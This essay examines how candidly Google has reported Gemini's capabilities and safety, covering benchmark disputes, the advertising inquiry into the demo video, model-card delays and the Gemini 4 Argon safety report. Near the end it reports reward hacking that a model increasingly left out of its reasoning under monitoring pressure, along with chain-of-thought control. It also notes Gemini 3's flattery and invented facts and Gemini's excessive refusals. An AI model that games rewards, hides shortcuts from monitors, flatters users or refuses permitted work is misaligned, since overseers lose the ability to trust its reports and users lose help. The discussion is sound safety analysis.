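Gemini Pro was the first of the larger models that outsiders could test. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it the same prompts as OpenAI's models on ten datasets. They found Pro slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo on every task, though Google had reported that Pro outperformed GPT-3.5. On 5-shot MMLU, Pro scored 64.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.8%, whereas Google had reported 71.8% for Pro and 70% for GPT-3.5.

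Part of the difference came from Google's content filters. Pro answered only 28% of the MMLU questions on human sexuality, and the researchers counted blocked answers as wrong. Pro also picked the last option, D, too often, and it made reasoning errors. In one problem, three friends swap books several times, like a written version of the cup game in Google's video, and Pro got the second swap wrong. A revision of the study later that month, with the filters off, still placed Pro slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on English tasks but ahead of it in translation.

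Akter and colleagues could not test Ultra, so their results provide little direct evidence about it, but they do show how much a score can change with the setup. Their 5-shot score for GPT-4 Turbo was 80.5%, well below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, and they could not tell whether the model or the prompts caused the difference.

Mowshowitz had already tried Ultra when Google released it in February 2024. In *AI 50 The Most Dangerous Thing* (2024), he wrote that the base model "seems to be better than GPT-4". He liked it for explanations and factual questions and made it his default, but complained that it refused too many requests and rarely estimated probabilities.

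A week later, he collected other, less favorable opinions in *The Third Gemini* (2024). One user ran a week of old GPT-4 programming prompts through Ultra and preferred Ultra's answers in 22 of 26 cases. Another compared the models for several days and found GPT-4 Turbo better at reasoning and coding, and Ultra better at creative writing and conversation. Ultra also made some embarrassing mistakes. When a tester said he owned three cars today and had sold two last year, it answered that he owned one. Mowshowitz suggested that the model had learned to assume people mention facts because they matter, which helps with ordinary requests but causes errors on trick questions. He thought this could explain how Ultra might win Google's own user-preference comparisons and still lose to GPT-4 on broad, demanding tests.

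Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, similarly described the model as "clearly a GPT-4 class model" after a month of informal testing, in One Useful Thing's *Google's Gemini Advanced* (2024). These were personal impressions, but they fit the small leads in Google's more even-handed comparisons.

Mowshowitz predicted in December that GPT-4 Turbo would still top the leaderboards for practical work with text. After Ultra's release, he ran two polls, one on general use and one on coding. More people preferred GPT-4 in both, which fit his forecast, although a majority considered Gemini at least roughly equal. Mowshowitz himself preferred Ultra, but he called that preference quirky and concluded that the models were "roughly on the same level."

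## What did the launch show about Google's candor on capabilities?

Mowshowitz's complaint about Google's benchmark claims was partly about safety. In his review of the launch, he wrote that he watches how honestly DeepMind reports capabilities and benchmarks, which he considers "an important sign for their commitment to safety". He saw "some worrying signs that they are willing to twist quite a ways." Google's actual safety precautions neither worried nor reassured him much.

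He did not explain the connection, and a flattering test score does no harm by itself. His remark makes most sense as an argument about trust. Until a developer releases a model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's reports. They can check some of those claims later, as users did when they compared Ultra with GPT-4. A claim that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to check, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. Outsiders can therefore judge how far to trust such claims by how accurate the developer's checkable claims were.

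Developers also have many of the same choices in safety tests as in benchmarks. Ultra scored 83.7% or 90.0% on MMLU, depending on how Google asked the questions. Suppose the questions had been about dangerous viruses, and Google had promised extra security for any model scoring above 88%. Google could have reported either score truthfully, but only the higher one would have required the extra security. A company that picks the method with the most convenient result on an ordinary benchmark might do the same on a safety test.

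The launch is a reason to read Google's safety reports closely, but it can't show that any particular safety result is wrong. The video was more misleading than the benchmark tables. It gave a false picture of how people could use the model, while the tables contained accurate scores but an uneven headline comparison. Neither was a safety report, so the argument depends on whether Google's habits carry over to its safety reports.

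### Would the exaggeration carry over?

One reason to doubt it is that different people make advertisements and run evaluations. JWS, a commenter on Bouchard's forum post *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (2023), drew this distinction. JWS did not question the Gemini researchers' integrity, but thought they were "losing the internal tug-of-war" with Google's marketing and strategy staff, and so regarded the launch report as closer to a press release than to an honest technical report.

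That excuses the researchers but offers little reassurance about safety. If marketing staff can influence a technical report, they can probably influence a safety report too. The researchers and marketing staff were also not clearly separate. The Gemini Team put the 30 records and the comparison with human experts in the abstract of its own report, and Vinyals, a leader of the research project, publicly defended the video.

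A harder objection to answer is that marketing staff gain by making a model look more capable than it is, whereas people writing a safety report would be tempted to make it look less dangerous. An inflated score makes a model look, if anything, more worrying. Google's exaggeration in December 2023 is therefore not direct evidence that it would understate a risk.

A willingness to describe a model in whatever way suits the occasion could carry over. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". It also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier GPT-4o, as Fortune reported. The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI had stronger models by then, but the company emphasized the model's strength to customers and its limits when explaining the missing report.

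The example also weakens Mowshowitz's argument because, if most AI companies present their models like this, an exaggerated launch is little evidence about Google in particular. Microsoft's reply to the MMLU record was just as selective.

The best defense of Google is that it published most of the damaging facts itself. On launch day, readers could find the 5-shot comparison that GPT-4 won and Chen's post with many of the typed prompts behind the video. A company determined to deceive people would hardly have released either. Casual viewers were still misled, but the main readers of safety reports are specialists who read appendices and footnotes, so this kind of disclosure protects them better than it protected the video's audience.

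Google's main fault at the launch was therefore what it emphasized. Similarly, important facts in a safety report could be hard to find or published only after people have started using the model.

### Holding back Ultra

Mowshowitz had fewer complaints about how Google handled the release itself. The launch report's section on responsible deployment covered familiar problems such as child safety, hate speech, harassment and factual errors. Mowshowitz thought this was the right focus for a model that was "not yet breaking any scary new ground", but he worried that Google had trained Gemini to refuse too much.

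Mowshowitz thought Google's biggest safety precaution was releasing Pro while holding back Ultra, which Google was "not even calling a safety precaution". In his view Pro was too weak to be dangerous, so its public release amounted to a "gigantic beta test". Google could use what it learned to evaluate and adjust Ultra.

Google did attribute Ultra's delay to safety in its launch announcement, explaining that checks on the model were unfinished. Mowshowitz was right only that Google did not present Pro as a trial run for Ultra.

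A trial of Pro could not replace tests of Ultra. Millions of conversations with Pro could show Google how people try to misuse a chatbot and which harmless requests it wrongly refuses, but not the dangers that arise from abilities only Ultra has. The version of Pro in Bard also accepted only text, so Google could learn little from it about the risks of pictures and sound. The tests of Ultra were therefore the more important part of the precaution, provided Google carried them out well.

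The delay may also have had commercial reasons. By announcing Ultra early, Google could claim to have passed GPT-4 in 2023 before it had a finished product. But a staged release reduces risk whatever the motive, and Google was more careful about who could use Ultra than about how it advertised the model. The Gemini Team also said in a footnote to the launch report that it planned to add more details before Ultra became generally available.

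### The advertising inquiry

The National Advertising Division later opened an inquiry into the video. The division reviews advertising in the United States as part of the advertising industry's system of self-regulation. It belongs to a nonprofit, BBB National Programs, rather than the government, and cannot fine anyone. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), a press release of 12 September, the inquiry was part of the division's routine monitoring, which includes rapidly developing technologies.

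The division asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to spoken and video prompts and how quickly it answered. The finished video differed most from Google's tests on these two points. The inquiry did not cover the benchmark scores.

Google agreed to unlist the standalone video and not to post it on other channels. An unlisted YouTube video doesn't appear in search results, but as Bouchard pointed out in a later note on the forum post, anyone with the link can still watch it. Google also kept the video available alongside Chen's explanation of how it was made.

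The division then closed the case without deciding whether the video had been misleading, and BBB National Programs stated that it "did not review the claims on their merits". For compliance purposes, however, the division will treat the claims as though it had recommended that Google discontinue them. Google said it was "pleased to accept" the resolution.

Kelley Drye added that the division was not concerned that people would be misled if they saw the video together with Chen's post. This supports the view that the main problem was showing the demonstration without its explanation, although the firm offered only "educated guesses" about the division's reasoning. It advised companies to make sure demonstrations reflect real performance and to clearly disclose material edits. It also noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the government's consumer protection agency, had warned advertisers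 in 2023 to keep claims about AI accurate and to disclose important limitations.

Google's decision to unlist the video gives some support to its critics, because Google would have had less reason to do so if it were confident that viewers understood the video. But settling is often easier than arguing a case, and Google gave up little by withdrawing the video, which by September 2024 was nine months old and promoted a model that Google was already replacing.

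### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google's later safety reporting provides more direct evidence about Mowshowitz's worry. Developers often release a new model with a model card, a document that describes the model's intended uses, limitations and test results. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that its absence appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings.

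One of these promises came from a code of conduct by the G7 group of wealthy democracies, which commits companies to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced AI systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google made similar commitments and also promised to be transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind told Fortune that the new model had undergone "pre-release testing", but Google had also promised to tell the public the results.

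Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro later in April, and Fortune reported that an expert on AI governance criticized it as meager. Fortune also found that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similar in length and detail and had drawn similar criticism. In one version of the 2.5 Pro card, Google described the training data only in broad categories such as web documents, code, images, audio and video, much as it had in the 2023 launch report.

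In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments with the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had labeled the first version experimental, but the public could already use it. The parliamentarians had a good case about the timing, because the commitments would achieve little if a company could avoid them by calling a public release experimental.

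There is less reason to think that Google was hiding a dangerous result. Google later reported that 2.5 Pro was significantly better than earlier Gemini models at some of the potentially dangerous tasks it tested, but had not reached any of the thresholds in Google's safety framework, which cover abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But outsiders could not examine the evidence before the release, when it would have been most useful. In this respect Google did worse than at the Gemini 1.0 launch, where the qualifying details at least came out on the same day.

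### Mowshowitz on Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report on the tests required by its safety framework. In *Gemini 3*, Mowshowitz called the model excellent but found the safety report "highly frustrating to read". He complained that it repeatedly "hides the football", meaning that Google withheld key information or made it hard to understand.

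This resembles Mowshowitz's 2023 complaint about the benchmarks, but he was now making it about safety disclosure. It is some evidence that the habit carried over, though it is one reader's judgment. Information that is hard to find also does less harm than missing information, so it matters how much of each there was.

Mowshowitz criticized Google's candor even though he believed Gemini 3 posed no "frontier safety problem", the kind of severe risk that safety frameworks are meant to catch. He did consider the model seriously misaligned in more ordinary ways. He thought it tried too hard to achieve its training objectives, even when they did not fit the conversation, and was therefore prone to invent facts and flatter its users.

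### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's disclosures about Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, are the best evidence on the company's side. The company presented its approach to safety and security in a blog post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long. The report covers outside testing for weapons-related risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and addresses whether the model noticed that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. It also has a section on the main assumptions behind Google's assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. The report's length doesn't guarantee candor, but that section gives critics what they need to challenge Google's conclusion.

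The report also contains an unwelcome result about reward hacking, from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a programming model might write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers.

Developers can often catch reward hacking by reading a model's chain of thought, which may openly describe the shortcut. If they penalize such passages, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

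In Google's run, the model's reasoning became less likely to mention its hacks as training went on. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on LessWrong, quotes the figures from the safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning omitted rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. The reasoning still mentioned most hacks, but someone who relied on it would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

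Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

The disclosure counts in Google's favor because outsiders could hardly have discovered the effect themselves. It was also useful to other developers, who could run into the same problem. And Google had to resist the temptation to make its safety record look clean, which is the one that matters for Mowshowitz's argument. However, publishing figures from a small run probably did Google little harm. Reporting a serious defect in a model already on sale would be a harder test of its candor.

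A company also cannot disclose what nobody has measured. Cheng noted that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought than any model available in October 2026. This ability could help a model keep evidence of bad behavior out of its reasoning. Nobody knew about it at the release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

Google's product announcements have changed less than its safety reports. About two weeks after Argon, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. As with Ultra in 2023, people heard about the record before they could try the model, but this time the benchmark at least came from another company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complained that "Google fails marketing forever". He added that the new model largely invalidated his review of Argon's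 safety documents, though that review could still serve as a starting point for judging Carbon.
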